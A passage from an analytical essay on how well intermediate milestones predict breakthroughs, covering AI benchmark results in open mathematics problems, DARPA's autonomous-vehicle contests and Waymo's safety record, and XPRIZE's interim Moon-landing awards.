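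Even so, Epoch AI later removed the first problem that AI had solved, a hypergraph problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. They had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian placed it in the lowest category but expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* states that on 31 July Epoch decided the problem had never been notable enough for the list, "regardless of the content of the AI solution".

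That is plausible, because a conjecture from 2019 is too recent to meet the requirement that problems be at least ten years old. But the ten-year rule comes from the expanded July list, when the AI solution was already known. In March, Epoch had also removed another problem that AI had solved, saying that no solution would be worth publishing. Both decisions may be correct, but as a result the current list shows fewer early AI successes than there were.

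Also on 31 July, Epoch withdrew two problems because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. One was the unknotting problem, which Epoch had used at launch as its example of a Breakthrough, the highest level. If a model had solved it before then, the verifier might have recorded a failure.

A verifier also can't confirm that a problem has no solution of the required form. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems, so nobody will know when AI has solved every solvable problem on the list. In September, Epoch withdrew another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough example existed.

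Epoch also changed how it divides credit between people and AI. At first it credited AI only with problems that AI had solved autonomously, and credited people with the rest. On 11 August it credited the M₂₃ solution to humans, after one of the solvers said that drawing a sharp line between human and AI reasoning would probably be impossible. On 16 September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and recommended counting these as AI solutions in analyses that need only two categories. A collaboration could therefore count as a human success in August and an AI success in September. The new label describes such work better, but a plot of AI's progress would show a jump that came partly from the rule change.

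### Tao's objections and the Erdős test

In April 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that AI models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He expanded on this objection in his August essay, writing that most of the evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much help people gave. It may also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

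Tom Adamczewski of Epoch and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, designed the test in *FrontierMath Erdős* to respond to this criticism. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. He had himself objected to people using the website to measure AI, because many of the problems were obscure and turned out to have easy solutions. From the 652 problems still open, he chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and apparently difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

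The test addresses most of Tao's points. Every model attempts the same list of problems, and Epoch reports the failures along with the successes. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no human help. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so correctness does not depend on a referee or on a verifier written for that one problem. The fixed list also addresses Adamczewski and Bloom's complaint that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems.

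Using open problems only partly prevents models from relying on the literature. No model can copy a complete solution, but a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and experts can take a long time to judge how much of a solution is new. Epoch's other test of unsolved problems, the Open Problems, has also become less transparent on one of Tao's points, because Epoch stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website in June.

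The results appeared on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

The 3% score depends on Astra's price. Epoch did not know the price when it ran the test and assumed about half the eventual figure, so runs could cost nearly twice the intended amount. Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom did not count. The score would have been 4% if OpenAI had set the price Epoch assumed. Astra solved the two counted problems consistently. Across all the runs, it succeeded in all six attempts at one and all four at the other.

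Further attempts with more money and different set-ups raised the number of conjectures Astra had solved at least once from two in the official run to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded.

The score also combines two skills, finding a proof and writing it in Lean, and a model may succeed at the first but fail at the second. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The argument filled 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines because the library lacked a deep result that the argument relied on.

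One of Astra's solutions shows how much a problem's importance and difficulty can differ. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k−2)n/2 links must contain every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. The claim is easy to prove for networks with twice as many links, and mathematicians had proved many special cases of the full conjecture.

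Astra's proof adds up the number of links the first point has in every possible ordering of the n points. If there are m links, the total is 2m(n−1)!, because each link has two ends and each end comes first in (n−1)! orderings. The proof then shows that if some tree on k points is missing, this total is at most (k−2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n−1)! gives m ≤ (k−2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption about the number of links. Proving the upper bound requires induction, but Bloom called the whole proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Ranking the problem's difficulty by its fame or age would have placed it far too high.

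### First Proof, a test between the tiers

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on new problems that the contributors have already solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never posted online. In the second round, the organisers gave ten such problems to four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Thirty referees judged 39 submissions without knowing their source. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

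The best result is 70% on First Proof and 3% on the Erdős test, although the costs are similar. One reason is that First Proof counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems passes, while 3% is the score of a single model. Referees can also pass a proof that needs minor revision, which Lean would reject. But most of the gap probably comes from the problems. The First Proof problems all have fairly short proofs that at least one mathematician has already found, while most of Bloom's selection had resisted decades of work. In mid-2026, an AI's success on ordinary research problems was weak evidence that it could solve the problems that whole fields were stuck on.

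### OpenAI's 4,000 attempts

Five weeks after the Erdős results, OpenAI published its October collection of proofs. It had tried a new internal model on about 4,000 open problems, and it released papers on 372 of them. The success rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any result that OpenAI released | 372 | 9% |
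| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

The second and third rows are calculated from percentages that Leech and colleagues gave on 10 October. OpenAI then described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and 42% had complete Lean proofs. The Lean row is a minimum for correct results, because OpenAI was still adding formal proofs. Nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues thought normal for research mathematics. By November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians generally agreed that the results ranged from Fields Medal level to "simply wrong".

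OpenAI met some of Tao's objections by disclosing how many problems it had tried and estimating the average amount of computing per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts this at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. However, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The average also excludes the computing used on the roughly 3,600 problems that the model failed to solve.

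The Erdős list allows a fairer comparison because Bloom chose it before the October release. By 1 September, AI had solved five of the 68 problems. By 29 October, the total solved by anyone, human or AI, was 17, a quarter of the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release.

### Did the lower tiers give warning?

AI progress roughly followed the tests' order of difficulty. Models improved on Tier 4 through late 2025 and solved their first Open Problem in March 2026. Models from May passed most of First Proof, and in August models began to solve Bloom's hard Erdős problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. The scores gave reason to expect that AI would eventually solve important open problems.

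They had much less reason to expect it within weeks. When Epoch published the 3% score, it described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon", which was a fair description of one model at $300 a problem. But OpenAI's agents finished the forced Navier–Stokes proof four days later, at a computing cost thousands of times higher, and the Riemann proof was 80 days away.

Part of the delay in the warning came from how Epoch tested the models. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the Open Problems in Epoch's test. Barreto and Price then got the hypergraph solution from the same model with their own prompting. When Epoch tried again with an improved set-up, three other models solved the problem in five of 12 attempts, while three older models failed in all 12. GPT-5.4 Pro could therefore already solve the hypergraph problem when it scored zero, but nobody had yet found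 the right way to use it.

Most of this came from models that outsiders could not test. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the October results came from an internal OpenAI model and that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal versions of Claude. The Hadamard matrix probably depended on similar advantages. A mathematician guesses in the blog post *new hadamard matrices* that it took new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and a good system for running the model in loops. The mathematician adds that Anthropic has the last three and most of the profession does not.

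The effects of better models and larger budgets are hard to separate, but the Erdős problems offer some evidence. Astra's extra $200,000 raised the number solved from two to five. The October model then solved many more, at an average cost per success probably not far from Epoch's $300 limit. This suggests that the better model mattered more than the money between September and October, although OpenAI did not have to fit a Lean proof into the same budget. Money clearly mattered for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says the zero-free strip for the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, so that result probably took much more computing than average.

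The tiers are therefore linked mostly through general progress, as better models raised the scores on everything. No technique from a solved Tier 4 problem is known to have helped with the Riemann hypothesis, and more Tier 4 solutions would not in themselves have brought proofs of the harder theorems any closer. The scores helped show how good the tested models were, but could not show how quickly the next ones would improve.

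Experts who studied the tests closely had the same difficulty. In a commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* in July 2026, the mathematician Dan Romik correctly predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year. He also expected any breakthrough proofs in that year to be fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects. But in October only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and the proof of the zero-free strip was 199 pages long.

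Romik had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain a limit of the Open Problems format. A verifier could check a nontrivial zero off the critical line, which would disprove the hypothesis, but it could not check a proof. The most important AI result of 2026 would therefore not have counted as a solution at any of the four levels.

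## The DARPA driving contests of 2004 to 2007

The DARPA driving contests give better evidence about prediction than lists of mathematical problems do, because dozens of teams took part, many entered more than once, and DARPA published how far each vehicle got.

In the defence authorisation act for 2001, Congress set the armed forces an end goal: "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The act specified only "remotely controlled technology", so vehicles steered by soldiers over radio would have met the goal. FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) called this a "seemingly impossible order" and described it as a goal for autonomous vehicles, but it was DARPA that decided to pursue vehicles that drive themselves.

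Congress had separately allowed DARPA to award cash prizes for research of military value. According to the agency's report to Congress (DARPA, 2006), it could award no more than $10 million a year in total and needed a senior Pentagon official's approval for any prize above $1 million.

### Speed before difficulty

According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), few research groups were developing self-driving military vehicles. They worked on hard navigation problems with prototypes that often moved very slowly, and assumed that better computers would later make the vehicles faster.

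DARPA started with easy navigation but required an average speed of about 15 to 20 mph, the lowest it considered useful to the military. A chart in its report plots the difficulty of navigation against speed. In the easiest case, the vehicle follows a dirt road and a dense list of waypoints, which are coordinates for it to pass through. The waypoints then become sparse and disappear, and in the hardest case the vehicle plans its own route. Each team had to build a complete vehicle instead of one good component, so harmful trade-offs between parts would also show up early.

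Like Richard Hamilton with the Poincaré conjecture, DARPA kept the feature that mattered most and made the problem easier in another respect.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles in a mock city |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Teams at the qualifying event | 21 | 43 | 35 |
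| Vehicles chosen for the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

### Three contests

In 2004 DARPA chose its semi-finalists from technical papers and some site visits, then tested them on a course of about 1.4 miles. Only eight teams completed it, so at least seven of the 15 finalists entered the final, which was a hundred times as long, without having finished the test course. Two finalists withdrew before the start, and four more never left the starting area. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team went furthest, driving 7.4 miles before its vehicle left the road on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another team's vehicle flipped over at its first right-angle turn.

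DARPA immediately announced a second race, with twice the prize and more screening. Teams sent in videos, and officials visited 118 teams to watch three runs on a 200-metre course. The 43 semi-finalists then drove a 2.5-mile route with a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite navigation. In the final, teams received the exact route only two hours before they started, and DARPA had closed the area for weeks so nobody could practise there.

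Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Red Team's faster car finished about 11 minutes later and won nothing, because there was only one prize. The cars that finished could follow a route across rough ground and avoid stationary obstacles, but they did not have to deal with traffic.

DARPA wrote that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cover militarily relevant distances at relevant speeds. It also said there was still no vehicle that could work close to people in places such as cities. The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, addressed part of that problem.

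For the Urban Challenge, DARPA also published a graded list of skills, which Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) reproduced. Basic navigation included staying in lane and making U-turns, basic traffic included queueing and taking turns at junctions, and advanced navigation came next. In April 2007, the MIT team reported in its *Technical Report — DARPA Urban Challenge* (2007) that its vehicles had all the basic navigation skills and some of the basic traffic skills. The team finished fourth in the contest seven months later.

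The final took place on a disused air base in California. According to DARPA, teams received the map two days ahead but got the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start. Thirty professional drivers in ordinary cars provided traffic, and judges scored the robots on their time and on how well they followed California's driving rules. By mid-morning, officials had removed almost half the field, including TerraMax, a huge truck they stopped just before it hit a building. MIT's and Cornell's cars bumped each other at low speed and kept going. Carnegie Mellon won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech.

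The streets had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The vehicles drove at up to 30 mph in good weather, on roads that DARPA had mapped for them, and officials were ready to stop any vehicle by radio. The vehicles had to work for only a few hours on one day.

### Did the leaders lead again?

Eleven teams reached the finals in both 2004 and 2005. When these teams are ranked against each other by the distance their best vehicle covered, the rank correlation between the two years is exactly zero. Red Team ranked first both years. Among the other ten, the correlation is about −0.34, though with so few teams that could easily be chance. SciAutonics fell from second to ninth, and ENSCO, whose vehicle had flipped in 2004, rose from eighth to third.

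The 2004 race was too hard to reveal which teams were good. The best vehicle covered 5% of the course, and problems such as a wire fence or a jammed brake determined how several teams ranked. When every team fails a milestone almost immediately, their ranking provides little information about how good they are.

Experience from 2004 did not help finalists finish in 2005 either. Two of the 11 experienced teams finished (Red Team, with two vehicles, and Oshkosh, with TerraMax), as did two of the ten others, including Stanford, which had formed its team only in July 2004. But experience was strongly linked to reaching the final. At least 11 of the 35 returning applicants got there, compared with at most 12 of the 160 new ones. Returning teams already had a vehicle and had learned from using it. They were also a more committed group, since weak teams are less likely to try again. The counts can't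 separate these explanations.

Tests held shortly before the 2005 race predicted performance much better. DARPA found that scores for the videos and site visits were correlated with performance in the final, and that results at the qualifying event were "highly correlated" with it, but it did not publish the coefficients. The close link is unsurprising, because the qualifying event took place within days of the race, with the same vehicles, on a course designed to resemble the desert. There were still exceptions. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to attempt the qualifying course, completed it on the first try but then covered only 23 of the race's 132 miles.

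The 2005 race was a better guide to 2007, at least at the top. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon swapped the first two places, and Virginia Tech rose from eighth to third. Oshkosh reached the final but did not finish. The Gray Team, which had come fourth in 2005, did not reach the final. Cornell, which had covered nine miles in 2005, completed the course in 2007.

Five of the 11 finalists in 2007 had also been in the 2005 final. Four of those five finished, compared with two of the other six. By Fisher's exact test, which was used earlier for an imaginary contest of 20 teams, luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to experience about one time in six. DARPA had barred teams from using federal money in the desert races, but before the Urban Challenge it gave 11 teams up to $1 million each, according to The Future of Things' *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007*. If a good result in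 2005 helped a team to get that money, part of its later success may have come from the funding.

### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA later ran a contest for disaster-response robots. Its two physical rounds were trials in December 2013 and finals in June 2015. The robots had to do jobs such as opening doors, climbing over rubble and turning valves. Official scores in the trials ranged from 0 to 27 out of a possible 32, so the trials separated strong teams from weak ones, which the 2004 race had not done.

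| Team | Rank in 2013 trials | Rank in 2015 finals |
|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT | 1 | Did not compete |
| IHMC Robotics | 2 | 2 |
| Tartan Rescue | 3 | 3 |
| MIT | 4 | 6 |
| RoboSimian | 5 | 5 |
| KAIST | 9 (tied) | 1 |

Google bought SCHAFT and withdrew it. The other four teams in the top five at the trials all finished in the top six of 23 in the final. The trials were therefore a good guide to which teams would do well, but not to which would win. As in 2007, money may have helped the leading teams, because DARPA offered them funding after the trials.

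A change in the rules plausibly explains the winner's rise. DARPA (2014) decided to make the finals harder because the teams had done so well in the trials. In the trials, each task was separate and safety ropes protected the robots from falls. The finals removed the ropes and gave each robot an hour to do all the tasks. Several robots fell over. The winner, the South Korean university KAIST, had made its robot much more stable by rebuilding it to kneel and roll on wheels. Falling did little harm in the trials, so the trial scores were a poor measure of the ability to stay upright, which became decisive in the finals.

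### Where the people and the lidar went

The clearest link between the contests and today's driverless taxis is the people involved. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technical director in 2007, joined the project and later ran it. One of the project's first engineers, Anthony Levandowski, had not been on a winning team. His Blue Team withdrew its motorcycle before the start in 2004 and failed to qualify in 2005. The project became the company Waymo in 2016.

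Methods also carried over from one contest to the next and into later work. Team DAD, a small entry from California, came third in 2004 and twelfth in 2005. For the 2005 race it built a rotating lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The device had 64 lasers and a view in every direction. DARPA mentioned it near the end of its report as an interesting innovation for which the team was seeking military customers. The team's founder, David Hall, sold the sensor through his company Velodyne. Five of the six finishers in 2007 had one on the roof, and so did Google's early cars.

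A funder who had backed only the teams that finished in 2005 would have missed Team DAD's lidar. This example could mislead, because people remember the lidar for having succeeded, and the contests produced many other devices that led nowhere. Still, DARPA required every semi-finalist to publish a technical paper, so useful ideas from losing teams could spread.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So *n* miles without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

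For a run of 132 miles without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/132, or one failure every 44 miles. A car that broke down or got stuck that often on average would still have a 5% chance of finishing the desert race. The Urban Challenge was a harder test of skill but a weaker test of reliability, since 60 miles without a failure rule out only rates worse than one failure every 20 miles.

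Counting the whole field gives a slightly better measure. In 2004 the 13 vehicles that attempted to start covered about 29 miles between them and all failed, which is one failure every 2.2 miles. In 2005 the 23 vehicles covered about 1,112 miles and 18 of them failed, or one every 62 miles. That is a roughly 28-fold improvement in 19 months, although the courses and many of the teams were different. The 2005 rate also shows how much luck affects a single race. If all 23 vehicles had been equally reliable, failing once every 62 miles on average, two or three of them would probably still have finished.

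In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death, which is equivalent to two million desert races. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies put the cars on sale.

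Waymo has now driven about that far, but it was already carrying passengers while it collected the evidence. It counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. At its earlier pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo still has not met the test as stated, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. If that crash counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and any further death raises it again. If only crashes that Waymo caused count, somebody has to judge fault, and the human figure has to exclude blameless drivers as well. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, while most of Waymo's driving has been in cities.

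More frequent kinds of harm are easier to measure. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the roads where it operates have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death. Testing against that rate takes only about 14 million miles without such a crash. Using crash reports that the regulator requires, Waymo calculates that its cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

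Serious injuries are a proxy for deaths here. The proxy is good if the same mistakes cause both, but it would be bad if the main danger were something rare, such as a faulty software update that reached thousands of cars on the same day.

### Forecasts and driverless taxis

The Urban Challenge gave driverless cars their first few hours in traffic. Two months later, in January 2008, General Motors, which had sponsored the winning car, forecast that driverless cars could be on the road by about 2018. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to them within five years. Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. As forecasts of a first service, both were two or three years too early, a fairly small error for such a new technology.

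They were much further off on scale. Waymo did not reach 14 cities until September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) add up to at least 3,600 vehicles. The service is now growing quickly. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

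Some of the delay came from problems the contests had left out. A team could have won the Urban Challenge with a car that could not recognise people. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

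The contests were also stricter than the taxi service about human help. Vehicles in the races had to be fully autonomous, while Waymo's cars can ask a remote team for help when they are unsure what to do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives the state regulator's figures for July to September 2026: 33.3 million miles and 161,824 stops for remote assistance, or one about every 206 miles. At that rate, a Waymo car would complete 132 miles without help only about half the time. City streets are harder than an empty desert, and asking for help is a much smaller problem than driving off a mountain road. But a fleet that provided 1.5 million rides in California in September still does not meet the contests' standard of autonomy. It doesn't need to, because a taxi company only needs its cars to stay safe while they wait and the help to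 be cheap.

The people and the lidar are good evidence that the contests contributed to this particular taxi service, but they don't show how much sooner it arrived as a result. Computers, cameras and machine learning all improved greatly between 2007 and 2020, and some company would probably have built driverless cars eventually without DARPA.

### The goal Congress set

According to Scientific American, DARPA was satisfied before the 2007 race that the military was on the right track. But the armed forces missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. In October 2015 the Abrams tank, the Bradley fighting vehicle and the Stryker, which all have human crews, were still the centrepieces of the Army's armoured and Stryker brigades, according to Feickert (2015) in *The Army’s M-1 Abrams, M-2/M-3 Bradley, and M-1126 Stryker*.

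The contests did not test most of what a combat vehicle does, such as fighting, hiding, or coping with an enemy who jams satellite signals. DARPA chose the 2005 route to represent supply missions, and the nearest military successors were also supply vehicles. Oshkosh demonstrated a driverless cargo truck to the Army in January 2006 and later developed a version of TerraMax for the Marines. DARPA had expected some of the technology to go into Future Combat Systems, a large Army modernisation programme, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

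The milestones led to a useful result that Congress had not asked for. Driving safely through a city is most of a taxi company's job, and the contests tested a good part of it. For the Army it was one requirement among many, and even a perfect score in 2007 would have been weak evidence that a vehicle could meet the others.

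## XPRIZE interim awards for Moon landing and carbon removal

The XPRIZE Foundation paid some teams partway through its contests for landing on the Moon and removing carbon dioxide from the air, whereas DARPA paid its prizes only to teams that finished. The foundation published the names of the teams it paid partway through, so we can compare how they did later with how the other teams did.

XPRIZE's first contest had no intermediate steps. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people 100 kilometres up, twice within two weeks. Burt Rutan's company won it on 4 October 2004 with SpaceShipOne, which carried one pilot and ballast in place of two passengers. Richard Branson had just licensed the technology and expected to take paying passengers by 2007. His company, Virgin Galactic, flew its first paying customers in June 2023, almost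 19 years after the prize. Blue Origin, which had not entered the contest, had flown paying customers two years earlier. The winning flights showed that a private craft could reach space, but a passenger service also has to fly often and safely. In 2014 SpaceShipOne's successor broke up in a test flight, killing the co-pilot.

### Moon landing and the need for money

In September 2007 XPRIZE and Google offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back high-definition video. A second team could win $5 million, and smaller awards brought the total to $30 million. According to Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (2018), the original deadline was 2014. XPRIZE moved it to the end of 2015, then to the end of 2016, and eventually to 31 March 2018.

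The interim awards came six years into the Moon contest, and no earlier XPRIZE had offered any. Scientific American's *X PRIZE Teams Shoot for Milestone Awards en Route to the Moon* described them as recognizing the teams' technical progress and how hard it was to finance. Robert Böhme, who founded the German team Part-Time Scientists, did not expect the money to cover a mission, but he valued an award as a way to show sponsors and investors that the team was building real hardware.

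XPRIZE would deduct any interim award from a grand or second prize that the team won later. The award was therefore an advance for teams that won one of those prizes, and the other teams could treat it as a grant.

### Tests that the teams wrote themselves

In late 2013 the teams proposed technical goals for the following year. Judges assessed how feasible each proposal was and how much it would help with the main task, then chose five teams to compete for 11 awards worth $6 million in total. In January 2015, when 18 teams were still in the contest, XPRIZE paid out nine of the awards, worth $5.25 million.

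The awards covered landing ($1 million each), mobility ($500,000) and imaging ($250,000). Stevens's *Google Lunar XPrize* reports that, for the mobility award, three teams drove rovers over simulated lunar ground. For the imaging award, Astrobotic had to capture, compress and transmit pictures and video in a simulated lunar environment.

SpaceNews reported that achievements "varied widely" even within a category, as the landing tests show. Moon Express built a prototype lander and flew it on a tether. Astrobotic used its software to guide another company's rocket to a powered landing, and separately tested an igniter for its own engine. TeamIndus loaded a structural model with weights, shook it and dropped it from one metre. All three received $1 million, so the award alone is not enough to tell what a team had tested.

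The judges refused TeamIndus an award for imaging and Moon Express an award for mobility. Moon Express planned to cover the required 500 metres by taking off again instead of driving. Its chief executive said he had no idea why the judges had turned the company down.

Nine of the 11 attempts succeeded at goals the teams had chosen, so the awards mostly reflect the judges' opinion of the original proposals. Taking part was optional. Some of the 13 teams without an award had never applied, and none had failed a test.

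### The teams' record since then

XPRIZE announced in January 2018 that nobody would launch in time, and the $20 million went unclaimed. These are the five award winners and SpaceIL, the most successful of the other teams:

| Team | Interim awards | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astrobotic (US) | Landing, mobility, imaging: $1.75 million | Lost its first lander in space in January 2024 |
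| Moon Express (US) | Landing, imaging: $1.25 million | No launch |
| TeamIndus (India) | Landing: $1 million | No launch |
| Part-Time Scientists (Germany) | Mobility, imaging: $750,000 | Insolvent in 2019, no launch |
| Hakuto, later ispace (Japan) | Mobility: $500,000 | Landers crashed in 2023 and 2025 |
| SpaceIL (Israel) | None | Lander crashed in 2019 |

Astrobotic was the only team to win in all three categories (CMU Robotics Institute, 2015). Its founder, Red Whittaker, had led Carnegie Mellon's teams in the DARPA driving contests. In early 2014, Astrobotic planned to fly to the Moon in October 2015, but it left the contest at the end of 2016 and did not launch until January 2024. In 2026 it agreed to sell itself to Voyager Technologies for $162 million, according to Space Daily's *Astrobotic spent 19 years building lunar landers without a venture-capital war chest* (2026), and the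 sale closed in July. In October, Gohd (2026) reported in *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test* that Astrobotic's second lander, Griffin, had passed its tests. Voyager aims to launch it before the end of the year.

TeamIndus had a launch contract with India's space agency but couldn't pay for it, and the agreement collapsed in January 2018. An American company, OrbitBeyond, later planned to use the team's lander. It won a $97 million order from NASA in 2019 but gave it up within about two months.

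SpaceIL got a lander into orbit around the Moon but lost it during the descent on 11 April 2019. XPRIZE gave the team $1 million anyway. SpaceIL began work on a second mission, but its main funder withdrew, as The Forward's *Israel’s first spaceship crashed on the lunar surface* reports. SpaceIL has since suspended the engineering work and laid off about 25 people, according to Ynetnews' *From moonshot to funding freeze*.

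Counting all 18 teams gives this table:

| | Teams in January 2015 | Later launched a lander towards the Moon | Landed intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim award | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0 |
| No interim award | 13 | 1 (8%) | 0 |

These numbers are very close to those of the imaginary contest described earlier, and just as inconclusive. If the awards were irrelevant, a split at least this favourable to the awards would occur about 17% of the time. The table also shows launches, which are only a step towards the goal. No entrant has landed intact, so nobody can tell whether the awards predicted landing.

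The limited evidence on landing doesn't favour the awards. Of the three teams with landing awards, only Astrobotic has launched anything, and its lander never reached lunar orbit. XPRIZE acknowledged at the time that Moon Express had done the most advanced landing tests, but it has never flown to the Moon. The two teams that got as far as a descent were ispace, whose award was for a rover, and SpaceIL, which had no award.

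### Launch money and complete spacecraft

The awards did not test whether a team could pay for its flight. TeamIndus and SpaceIL each needed more than $50 million, according to Physics Today, and had not raised it by January 2018. A landing award covered less than 2% of that. TeamIndus's failure to pay for its rocket also eliminated Hakuto, which had arranged to send its rover on the same lander.

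XPRIZE eventually required teams to have a launch contract by the end of 2016 to stay in the contest. Five teams had one: SpaceIL, Moon Express, TeamIndus, Hakuto and Synergy Moon. Two of those five, SpaceIL and Hakuto's successor ispace, have since launched landers, compared with one of the other 13. The launch contracts were therefore exactly as good a predictor as the interim awards, although they picked out different teams. A contract is a limited predictor because the team may be unable to keep up the payments.

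XPRIZE also gave separate awards for landing systems, rovers and cameras but none for a complete spacecraft, whereas DARPA had tested whole vehicles. The missions then failed in ways that tests of the separate parts could not reveal. Soon after launch, a helium valve on Astrobotic's lander did not close properly, which ruptured a propellant tank. Astrobotic had won $1 million partly for its landing software, but the lander never attempted a landing.

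The crashes had more to do with landing, though they too involved several systems. A sensor fault on SpaceIL's craft set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine. In 2023 the software on ispace's first lander rejected a correct altitude reading as the craft crossed a crater rim, and the craft hovered about five kilometres up until it ran out of fuel. In 2025 the laser altimeter on ispace's second lander was too slow to produce usable readings. After that crash Mehta (2025), in *Moon Monday #228*, called for private companies to test their landers more widely and do more of the testing together.

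How much progress a team appears to have made depends on the milestone chosen. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026), which will launch ispace's third lander in 2028, said when announcing the contract that ispace's two missions had shown the company could "reliably reach lunar orbit". Both missions did reach orbit, but they ended in crashes.

The companies that did land had not entered the contest. Intuitive Machines put a lander on the Moon in February 2024, and it tipped over but kept transmitting. Firefly Aerospace landed Blue Ghost upright in March 2025. *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) calls this the first completely successful commercial Moon landing. NASA was paying both companies to deliver its instruments. Astrobotic had the same kind of NASA contract and failed, so the contracts don't explain the different outcomes, but they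 gave all three companies a customer that paid for far more than a prototype.

Nobody has yet met the requirements XPRIZE set in 2007. Neither Intuitive Machines nor Firefly would have won the prize, because NASA funded their missions and neither lander travelled 500 metres.

### Carbon removal, from 1,133 teams to 15

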